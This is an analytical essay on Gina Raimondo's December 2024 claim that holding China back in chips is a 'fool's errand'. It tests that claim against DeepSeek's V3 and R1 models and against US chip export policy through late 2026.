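# Gina Raimondo's December 2024 claim that holding China back is a "fool's errand", and how it has held up

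## What Raimondo said in December 2024 and what it claimed

Gina Raimondo was US Secretary of Commerce under President Joe Biden from 2021 to January 2025. Her department ran both parts of Biden's policy on computer chips: export controls, which require a US government licence to sell AI chips and chipmaking machines to listed countries or buyers, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which pays companies to make chips and do chip research in the United States. In an interview that the Wall Street Journal published online on 22 December 2024 and in print the next day, she said that the CHIPS Act mattered more than the controls and that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand".

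The interview was about chips and technology in general. Applying her claim to AI is an inference, though a natural one, since slowing Chinese AI was a stated aim of the export controls she ran.

### The controls and the CHIPS Act

Companies train and run large AI models on big clusters of specialised chips, most of them designed by the American firm Nvidia. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) ties the US controls directly to this need for computing power, or compute. A country can get compute by buying chips or by making them, so the controls cover both the chips and the machines that make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the controls, issued them in three main rounds.

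- **October 2022.** BIS set out the first round in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). It required licences for advanced AI chips, for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers, and for equipment going to Chinese factories that make chips past certain thresholds (for processors, the 14- and 16-nanometre generations and anything newer). Chinese-owned factories faced a "presumption of denial".
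- **October 2023.** Nvidia had answered the first round with the H800 and A800, versions of its best chips built for China. They exchanged data with other chips at 300 and 400 gigabytes a second, safely below the limit of 600, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. BIS dropped that limit. As it explained in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), it now restricted any chip above either a threshold for performance or a new one for performance density, and it extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.
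- **2 December 2024.** Three weeks before the interview, BIS added 24 types of chipmaking machine and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. It also put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, its list of foreign buyers who need a special licence. *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), the bureau's announcement, gave two objectives: "slowing" China's development of advanced AI with military uses, and impairing its effort to build a chip industry of its own.

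The CHIPS Act is meant to strengthen the American chip industry. Sargent, Sutter and Singh (2023), in *Frequently Asked Questions: CHIPS Act of 2022*, a Congressional Research Service guide, put its total funding at $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for building and equipping factories and $11 billion for research. The US share of the world's chipmaking capacity had fallen from about 36% in 1990 to about 10% in 2020, and none of the most advanced capacity was in the country. Fortune (2024) reported that the Commerce Department had allocated nearly 85% of the grants by April 2024.

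### Her words and the reporters' words

The interview is known for a few short quotations, but the article around them is worded more strongly than they are. Ward and Fitch (2024), in *Raimondo: U.S. Needs to Invest to Win Chip Race*, opened by saying in their own words that, according to her, efforts to restrict China's access to technology "haven't held back the country's progress". They quoted her calling the attempt to hold China back a "fool's errand", saying that the CHIPS Act "matters more than export controls", and advising the US to "run faster" and innovate more, because "the only way to beat China is to stay ahead of them".

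Raimondo also called the controls "speed bumps", but only those two words are quoted from her. In the fuller text, which Daniel Nenni reposted on the chip-industry forum SemiWiki, the phrase "little more than" speed bumps is the reporters' wording. In the same sentence, they paraphrase her view that efforts to keep sensitive technology from Beijing remain important.

The metaphor and the paraphrase do not fit together very well. Someone who calls the controls a speed bump concedes that China will get through, but also asserts that it will lose time on the way. Later coverage missed this. Saxena, in *Trying to Restrict China in Chips a Fool's Errand*, reported Raimondo as saying that the controls "had not slowed" China's push, which is nowhere in her quoted words.

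In the interview, she also sounded unimpressed by the phone Huawei had released in August 2023, while she was visiting China, saying "it's not a very good phone". It had a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip, more advanced than anything Washington had hoped to let China produce, and US officials took the timing of the release as a taunt.

### A change of mind, or of emphasis

A year earlier, in December 2023, Raimondo had sounded very different. "We cannot let China get these chips. Period," she told a defence forum in California (Martin, 2023, *'We cannot let China get these chips'*). If Nvidia redesigned a chip to get around the limits and still do AI, she said, she would "control it the very next day". She asked Congress for more money for BIS, comparing its $200 million budget to the cost of a few fighter jets. That same month she said the chip controls aimed to "stop China from developing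 frontier artificial intelligence models", a phrase that caused some confusion in the industry, according to The Wire China's *The Industry View of U.S. Export Controls* (2024). Frontier models are the most capable ones publicly available at a given date.

Yet in another interview, in December 2023, she had already ranked the two policies as she would a year later, and used the same slogan. She described an offensive strategy, the CHIPS Act ("the most important thing we can do, run faster than China"), and a defensive one, denying China the best technology (transcript in Michigan Public's *The U.S. supports China's growth if it 'plays by the rules'*).

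In Beijing in August 2023, Raimondo told Vice Premier He Lifeng that the US did not seek "to hold China's economy back", as quoted by Confino (2023) in *Biden's commerce chief just denied the U.S. is breaking up with China*. The remark does not show that she never wanted to hold China back at all, as people sometimes suggest. It was about China's economy, and on the same trip she refused to negotiate over national security, which included the chip controls.

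Her expectations of the controls did shift. In April 2024 she told CBS that Huawei's chip was "years behind" American ones and presented the gap as a success of the controls. On 2 December 2024 she still called the new rules the "strongest" ever enacted, Stars and Stripes (2024) reported. Twenty days later she described the controls as speed bumps. The politics of that month may explain some of the difference. President-elect Donald Trump had called the CHIPS Act "so bad" and wanted tariffs in place of subsidies, so the spending was the programme that needed defending.

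Her later comments are consistent with this. McKinsey's undated interview, *Gina Raimondo on bolstering US competitiveness*, is from 2025 at the earliest, because she discusses Trump's triple-digit tariffs in it. She said that export controls "have to be precision strikes", confined to the most sophisticated chips and the equipment for making them, where the US is truly ahead. She also said it would be foolish to let China have technology it could use against the United States. She would have had no reason to say how to aim controls if she thought they were useless. The best reading is that she kept her ranking but gave up, at least in public, the idea that controls could "stop" anything.

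### How supporters and critics took it

Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, ran the controls day to day. At a CSIS event on 14 January 2025, an online questioner asked him whether Raimondo, his boss, was calling his strategy foolish. According to the transcript, *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology* (2025), he said her point was that the CHIPS money was critical, "not that what we're doing in BIS is worthless". He compared his own job to running down an alley throwing garbage cans behind him, which helps, but you still have to run. Gregory Allen, the CSIS researcher who joined him on stage, suggested "necessary, but not sufficient", and Estevez agreed. Estevez was hardly a neutral interpreter, but his account fits what Raimondo had been saying since 2023.

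Opponents of the controls took her remark as an admission. Asia Times ran the headline *Outgoing Raimondo admits China chip war a 'fool's errand'*. *Biden administration trying to straightjacket its successor* (2024), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, cited her words alongside the administration's decision, a day after the interview appeared, to open a trade investigation into China's older-generation chips. Van Gerven's *US Commerce Secretary* (2025), in the Dutch trade press, also took her to mean that the restrictions were largely ineffective. But it reported a contrary opinion from Christophe Fouquet, chief executive of ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the most advanced chips. Fouquet had just called the ban on selling them to China "quite effective" and said it left the Chinese industry 10 to 15 years behind.

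Advocates of tougher controls had also criticised the existing ones before she spoke. In *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024), a discussion of the December rules, Schneider said the controls were not slowing China's chip industry as intended. He blamed loopholes, delay and concessions to American firms. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst on the same panel, said China's share of the big equipment makers' sales had jumped from around 30% to the high 40s after the first round of controls, because buyers discovered how much they could still get. Allen, also on the panel, thought Chinese buyers had bought three to five years' worth of equipment. The House Select Committee on China (2024) announced that its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, had written to Raimondo on 5 December to demand that she close the loopholes. If these critics are right, the disappointing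 results up to 2024 reflect leaky controls and are weak evidence of what strict ones could do.

### Three claims and how to test them

Her judgment comes apart into three claims: controls cannot stop China, controls do slow it, and investment at home matters more than controls.

**Controls cannot stop China.** The meaning of "stop" is unclear because officials kept changing the goal. In 2022 it was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", in the words of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan (quoted in Arnold & Porter, 2022). In December 2023 it was to stop Chinese frontier models, and a year later it was to slow them. If the claim is only that China will eventually reach advanced AI, hardly anyone disputed it. At CSIS, Estevez asked himself whether the US would stop China from developing models and said "the realistic answer is no". Hogan's *Export Controls Are Only a Short-Term Solution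 to China's Chip Progress* (2023) made a similar argument about chips a year before the interview, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) repeated the point about AI.

A stricter version of the claim is worth testing, namely that Chinese labs stay within reach of the frontier while the controls are in force. A fairly steady lag between a US model reaching a level of capability and a Chinese model matching it would support this. A lag that grew year after year would count against it, as would Chinese labs dropping out of the race for lack of chips. A strong model trained on Huawei's chips is much better evidence for Raimondo than one trained on Nvidia chips that the rules still allowed at the time. The models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that made headlines a month after the interview were trained on such Nvidia chips.

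**Controls do slow China.** This claim is the hardest of the three to check because it requires comparing the world we have with one without controls. Suppose Chinese labs trail by eight months. If they would have trailed by only two with free access to chips, the controls set them back six months. If they would have trailed by eight anyway, for lack of money or experience, the controls did not add to the lag. The observed lag is the same in both cases. Controls could be working even if the lag is shrinking, since it might have shrunk faster without them.

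Controls could also speed up China's progress. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings commentary arguing that they "may actually be accelerating" it by forcing engineers to do more with less compute. A related charge is that controls push China into building its own chip industry. Estevez replied that China would have done so without them, since Beijing had set out on that path with its Made in China 2025 plan, years before the controls. Allen added that China had built up its electric-car industry with no export controls to provoke it.

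No one can observe how China would have done without the controls, so the evidence has to come from how they affect its AI development. Allen reported, citing someone in touch with Huawei's suppliers, that as of November 2024 only 20% of the AI chips its manufacturer produced were usable, and that the equipment limiting output was under US controls. Shortages like that, Chinese developers naming chips as their main constraint, or a lag that changed when the rules tightened or loosened would all support the claim that the controls slow China. Plentiful compute in China at world prices would count against it. Higher costs alone are weaker evidence than they seem, because labs can adapt. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls made AI development in China costlier and less certain, but also that Chinese labs responded with more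 efficient models and software. The data are also limited. The database behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only 10 to 20% of China's AI computing performance, and its compilers suspect that the controls have made Chinese owners more secretive.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* ties the value of a delay to how soon transformative AI arrives. A year's delay could be decisive if it arrives in two or three years, but fairly trivial if it takes a decade or more.

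**Investment at home matters more than controls.** Raimondo compared the controls specifically with the CHIPS Act. A broader version of the claim, which also counts private spending on data centres and research, is different and easier to defend. American AI could race ahead on private money even if the CHIPS Act contributed almost nothing. Most of the act's money goes to factories, and she set a long timeline for those herself, hoping in December 2023 for ten or more new leading-edge manufacturers "a decade from now".

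Her narrow claim would be supported if American factories built with CHIPS money produced enough advanced AI chips to widen the US lead. It would be weakened if the lead survived mainly because China could not get chips, or if the lead shrank quickly once Washington let China buy more. Because subsidies speed up the United States and controls slow down China, a wide American lead alone would not show which policy produced it.

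## DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models and the dispute over what they showed

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou that the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer spun off in 2023 and funded from its own profits. On 26 December 2024, four days after Raimondo's interview appeared, DeepSeek released a language model called V3. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Both are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

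### How good the models were

V3's natural rivals were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and R1's was OpenAI's reasoning model, o1. DeepSeek's researchers compared all five models in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper that Nature later published. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model got right.

| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | V3 | o1 | R1 |
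|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA (recall of obscure facts) | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

V3 was far ahead in mathematics but behind Claude on the other three tests. R1 roughly tied with o1 in mathematics and software but trailed it in science and factual recall. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports, because o1 was hard to access from mainland China.

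US labs had also made progress by then. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *DeepSeek Debates* that GPT-4o dated from May 2024 and that OpenAI had already shown results for o3, a much stronger successor to o1. They considered Google's reasoning model, released a month before R1, as good as R1 and cheaper to use.

V3 got little attention outside the field, but R1 got a great deal, and on Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost close to $600 billion in market value, the biggest drop ever for a US company, according to NBC DFW. Fortune (2025) reported falls of over 19% at the chip designer Broadcom and over 15% at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Many people had concluded that good AI would now need far fewer chips. The crash reflected that expectation about demand, so it is poor evidence for or against export controls. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic,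 called the crash "baffling" in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published that month.

### The $5.6 million figure

Much of the excitement was about how little V3 had cost to train. DeepSeek had published the figure a month earlier, in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The main training run, on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), took 2.664 million chip-hours. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million.

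- 2,788,000 chip-hours ÷ 2,048 chips ≈ 1,361 hours, or about 57 days
- 2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 an hour ≈ $5.6 million

The $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued on 27 January that the number was plausible, though some people thought it was impossibly low. He estimated that V3 needs about 333 billion calculations per token, or 4.9 × 10²⁴ for the whole training set. The cluster could do at most 3.97 × 10¹⁸ a second, so at full speed it would have needed about 14 days. The main run lasted about 54 days, so the chips only had to average a little over a quarter of their peak speed. This check is limited because, as Amodei noted, outsiders can verify the size of the model but not the number of tokens.

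The bigger problem is that people compared the $5.6 million cost of one successful training run with the billions that US companies spend in total. DeepSeek said in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and test runs. It also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. Amodei put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's", which makes V3 several times cheaper to train, but not hundreds of times cheaper.

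### How DeepSeek saved compute

The H800 does the arithmetic used in AI as fast as the H100, the chip Nvidia sold elsewhere. The main difference is a slower link between chips in the same server, at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. Large models are spread over many chips that constantly exchange results, so a slow link can leave chips idle until data arrives. Three of DeepSeek's engineering choices account for much of the saving.

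V3 is a "mixture of experts" model. An ordinary language model uses all its parameters to process every token. Most of V3's layers instead contain 256 small networks, called experts, plus another that always runs. For each token, the model scores the 256 experts and activates only the eight with the highest scores. As a result, only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters (about 5.5%) are active for each token, and the amount of calculation depends on that smaller number.

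DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. The lower precision risks larger rounding errors, since 8 bits can represent only 256 values. When numbers share a scale, one unusually large number can make it too coarse for the rest. The engineers therefore scaled numbers in small groups, so that an outlier affects only its own group, and regularly moved running totals into a more precise format. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's.

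DeepSeek's third measure reduced the time chips spent waiting for data. The experts sit on different servers, so each token's data has to travel to its experts and back, and at first this took about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, works on two chunks of data at once, so the chip can calculate on one while the other is travelling. If the two tasks take equally long and overlap perfectly, the total time halves. However, 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip have to handle this traffic instead of doing calculations.

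R1 was cheaper still, because it started from V3. The researchers first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, without any worked examples from humans. It produced 16 answers to each question, and a simple program rewarded those that were correct and in the right format. The training then compared each answer's reward, *r*, with the rest of its group:

advantage = (*r* − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

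If 4 of 16 answers are right and only correctness counts, the right ones get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. Older methods need a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how good an answer is. R1-Zero's score on the AIME mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. To make R1, the team added examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training.

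Guo and colleagues reported that all this took 147,000 chip-hours on 512 H800s, or $294,000 at the same assumed price. That figure excludes the cost of training V3 and of the preparatory experiments, the latter run on older A100 chips.

### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after Nvidia's fall, argued that the controls had backfired by making Chinese engineers more efficient. Thompson added technical detail to this argument, writing that V3's design decisions "only make sense if you are constrained to the H800". With H100s, DeepSeek would probably have used a bigger cluster and skipped many of the optimisations, as US labs had, because buying better chips was easier.

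Thompson is right about some of the decisions. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek's engineers explained that they avoided splitting single calculations across chips during training because the slower link made this inefficient. But the mixture of experts is an unlikely response to a slow link, since it increases the traffic between chips, and Thompson himself mentions that GPT-4 was believed to use one. Leading US labs had also been training with 8-bit numbers for some time, according to Patel and colleagues. DualPipe is a mixed case because the engineers list it among their adaptations to the H800, but much of the traffic it hides runs between servers, over a separate network that Nvidia had not slowed down.

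In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng described another of the company's main innovations, a way of compressing the memory a model needs while running. It began with a young researcher who wanted to design an alternative to the standard method, and a team then spent months getting it to work. But Liang also said that DeepSeek studied new model structures to get more capability from "limited resources".

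The scarcity argument also doesn't easily explain why DeepSeek stood out for efficiency, since the controls applied to every Chinese lab and DeepSeek was unusually well supplied with chips. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any controls, and the Chinese interviewer described DeepSeek as the only company outside the tech giants with such a reserve. If shortage were the main cause, one might expect a start-up with fewer chips to have become this efficient first, although a lab needs a fair number of chips to experiment at all.

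V3's low cost may reflect the normal decline in training costs. Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about fourfold a year. He judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind the best US models of a year earlier, so a cost eight times lower would be normal progress. These are rough guesses from someone who runs a competitor and had called for stricter controls a few weeks before, but Patel and colleagues cited the same fourfold rate. The controls clearly influenced what DeepSeek's engineers worked on, but there is much less evidence that DeepSeek ended up better off than it would have been with all the H100s it wanted.

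### Had the controls been tested?

On the opposite reading, DeepSeek's success showed little about the controls because they had hardly affected it yet. Companies in China could legally buy the H800 until October 2023, and an analysis on ChinaTalk found that the chip performed much like the H100 for DeepSeek's workloads. Patel and colleagues believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of that generation, including around 10,000 H800s. If so, training V3 took only a fifth of DeepSeek's H800s. Many of the other chips in the estimate were H20s, delivered or on order, which were still legal in January 2025. The estimate also included about 10,000 H100s, which would have had to be smuggled, but Nvidia said DeepSeek had complied with the rules, and Thompson thought DeepSeek had probably used legal chips.

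This is a good reason not to treat V3 as a test of strict controls, but it is a weaker defence of the controls the United States actually had. Washington wrote a limit that Nvidia could design around, and took a year to close the gap. Raimondo was judging the policy as she had run it, including its loopholes. Attributing every Chinese success to a loophole would also make it impossible for any success to count as evidence against the controls.

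Amodei also argued that efficiency helps whoever has more chips. If a new method doubles what each chip can do, a lab with 100,000 chips still has ten times the computing power of a lab with 10,000. DeepSeek had published its methods, and Patel and colleagues expected Western labs to copy them almost immediately. Amodei thought building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips, which are much harder to smuggle than tens of thousands.

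The argument works if the aim is to stay ahead, but not if it is to keep China from reaching a fixed level, such as a model good enough for a particular military use. Every gain in efficiency lowers the number of chips China needs to reach that level, however many the United States has.

### What one company can show

Both sides accepted that a Chinese lab had come close to the frontier while the controls were in force. Amodei, who defended the controls, described V3 as close to US models that were 7 to 10 months older. That supports Raimondo's claim that controls cannot stop China, because one lab is enough to disprove the idea that they could keep every Chinese lab away from the frontier. But DeepSeek used Nvidia chips from the period when they could legally be sold to China, which left open whether Chinese labs could keep up once those chips were out of date. The speed with which R1 matched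 o1, which OpenAI had previewed only in September, is also a poor guide to how quickly Chinese labs would catch up later. Training models to reason was new and cheap at the time, and Patel and colleagues expected catching up to take longer as labs spent more on it.

DeepSeek's case is much less useful for judging whether the controls slow China, because nobody knows what the company would have built without them. The best evidence from this episode is Liang's testimony. When asked in July 2024 about raising funds, he said that money had "never been the problem for us" and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also estimated that Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result: twice as much because of weaker model designs and training methods, and double that because they learned less from the same data. A Chinese founder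 may have reasons to blame American rules, but he said this to a Chinese outlet six months before his company became famous. His account is hard to reconcile with Amodei's view that DeepSeek was not substantially more constrained than its US rivals, though it does not show how many months the company lost.

V3 and R1 show almost nothing about the CHIPS Act. They do suggest that a small, talented team can make up for a good deal of money, and Liang made a similar point: "More investments do not equal more innovation." His position seems to have shifted since. DeepSeek raised more than $7 billion in May 2026, its first outside funding, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. In minutes of an investor meeting, which neither he nor the company has confirmed, Liang attributed all of China's shortfall in AI to computing power and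 named both the chip restrictions and China's lower investment as obstacles.

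## US chip policy from January 2025 to December 2026

On 13 January 2025, three weeks after the interview appeared, Raimondo's department issued the widest chip controls of Biden's term. Earlier rules had focused on China and a limited group of other countries, but the new one, known as the diffusion rule, applied worldwide. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, it barred sales to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, capped them for about 120 other countries and exempted 18 allies. The caps also affected China, because Chinese companies that cannot buy chips at home can try to get them through other countries.

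The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave exporters 120 days, until 15 May, to comply with most of the rule. The Trump administration withdrew it on 13 May. The administration said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new requirements and harmed relations with other countries, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). BIS promised a replacement. It stopped enforcing the rule but left it on the books for another 18 months, which later caused problems.

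### The H20

The administration had meanwhile tightened the rules on China itself. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that selling the H20 to China would require a licence, citing the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rules, whose thresholds covered only arithmetic performance. The chip is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory, which helps most when a finished model is answering users. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

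In July the administration changed its mind, and Nvidia announced that officials had promised it licences to sell the H20 in China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, said that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He also linked the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips in China in return for the licences. This is hard to reconcile with the reason given in April, because sharing the revenue does not make the chips less useful in supercomputers.

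Chinese companies bought few of the chips, because Beijing discouraged the purchases that Washington had just allowed. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied. Officials then pressed Chinese companies to avoid the chip. In September, according to the Financial Times, they told the largest companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October. So from the summer of 2025, Beijing itself caused at least part of China's shortage of Nvidia chips, partly to create demand for Chinese ones.

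### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip that it sold worldwide, with the US government taking 25%. He said this would support American jobs and preserve the US lead in AI. Nvidia still could not sell China its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

BIS compares chips by "total processing performance", which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. With 8-bit numbers, the chips compare as follows:

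- H20: 296 × 8 ≈ 2,400
- H200: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800
- B200 (a Blackwell chip): 4,500 × 8 = 36,000

The H200 is almost seven times as fast as the H20 at arithmetic and a little under half as fast as the B200. The 2023 rules had required a licence for chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on 15 January. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such licences. It now agreed to review applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900, just under the performance limit.

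The conditions mostly protect American customers. An exporter has to certify that sales to China will not delay any US order, and that its total shipments of a product to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers. A US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are what the exporter described. Chinese buyers have to screen the people who use the chips remotely.

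BIS said the change was necessary to secure the benefits of US leadership in AI, but did not explain in the rule how selling China better chips would do that. The most likely explanation is Lutnick's argument about dependence. That argument works only if Chinese companies keep buying American chips once they have good ones of their own, and Beijing's behaviour in 2025 suggested that it would not let them. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told import agents the H200 was not permitted. Two weeks later it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch.

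### How many chips China could buy

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing records on 19 November 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) described them as the most detailed disclosure in the history of the law on export controls. According to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs across 21 applications as of 11 May 2026, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had requested.

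The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four as having ties to the Chinese military, although it added some buyers to that list only after BIS had approved their licences, according to a Bloomberg Law report cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approved total is about 430 times the 2,048 weaker chips DeepSeek used to train V3.

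A licence permits a sale, but the customer still has to place an order, the chips have to pass the laboratory test, and Beijing has to let them in. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), the entries in the published records are labelled "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia told the Associated Press that it had made "limited shipments" under the programme, all authorised, and had since stopped despite holding approvals. The number of chips that arrived is not public, so the 879,868 approved is best treated as an upper limit on what these licences could have added to China's supply by May.

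### Subsidiaries abroad

Chinese companies also had ways to get American computing power without a licence, such as buying through a subsidiary in another country. BIS had required licences for such sales since late 2023, and the January 2026 rule kept the presumption of refusal, even for chips the same company might now be allowed to receive in China.

The diffusion rule had rewritten this older requirement as part of a worldwide one. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the new rule, companies began to ask whether the old requirement had lapsed too, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). On 29 May 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. On Sunday 31 May, BIS stated in guidance that the requirement predated the diffusion rule and still applied.

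BIS maintained that it had enforced the requirement all along. Bloomberg reported that some officials privately disagreed and suspected that companies had shipped Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore without licences. The gap between the withdrawal in May 2025 and the guidance was about a year, not the nearly 18 months that Tech Times reported. The guidance also did little about chips already delivered, since it let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using theirs. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, noted that the guidance did not define the term.

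In September 2025 a related BIS rule extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Six weeks later, the administration suspended it for a year, starting 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce with Beijing (Federal Register, 2025).

### Smuggling

Other chips reached China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. On the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department revealed a case involving at least $160 million in smuggled H100s and H200s.

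The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cited reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia had made $12 billion in deals and that some of the chips may have been sent on to China. The Commerce and Justice departments said in a joint statement that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. No court has ruled on the allegations.

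Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he added that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

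Huang's admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, since it was against his company's interest, but it does not show how much. His private House interview earlier that week did not settle much either. He answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the committees' summary, reported in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (5 December 2026).

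### Renting chips by remote access

Chinese labs can train models on chips they do not own by renting time in data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia. The chips never enter China, and until November 2026 the export rules largely did not cover such rentals. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that a bill to cover them had passed the House but not the Senate. This gap could matter more than the H200 licences, because data centres abroad can legally hold the Blackwell chips that the US refuses to sell to China.

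The Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026, days after Huang temporarily resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies.

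It also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, though companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. It repealed the diffusion rule as well, 18 months after BIS announced its end. The new list of countries revives part of what that rule would have done by again controlling sales to third countries to keep chips from China.

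The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It allows 90 days for existing arrangements, so its full effect cannot appear before mid-February 2027.

### Whether the restrictions now suffice

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which is an odd detail for a press release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly accused Lutnick's department of acting too late on Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

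On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that no more were needed on older Nvidia chips. He was defending a rule his own department had written that week. The January policy still allowed BIS to license H200s. Nvidia had stopped shipping them but could apply to start again.

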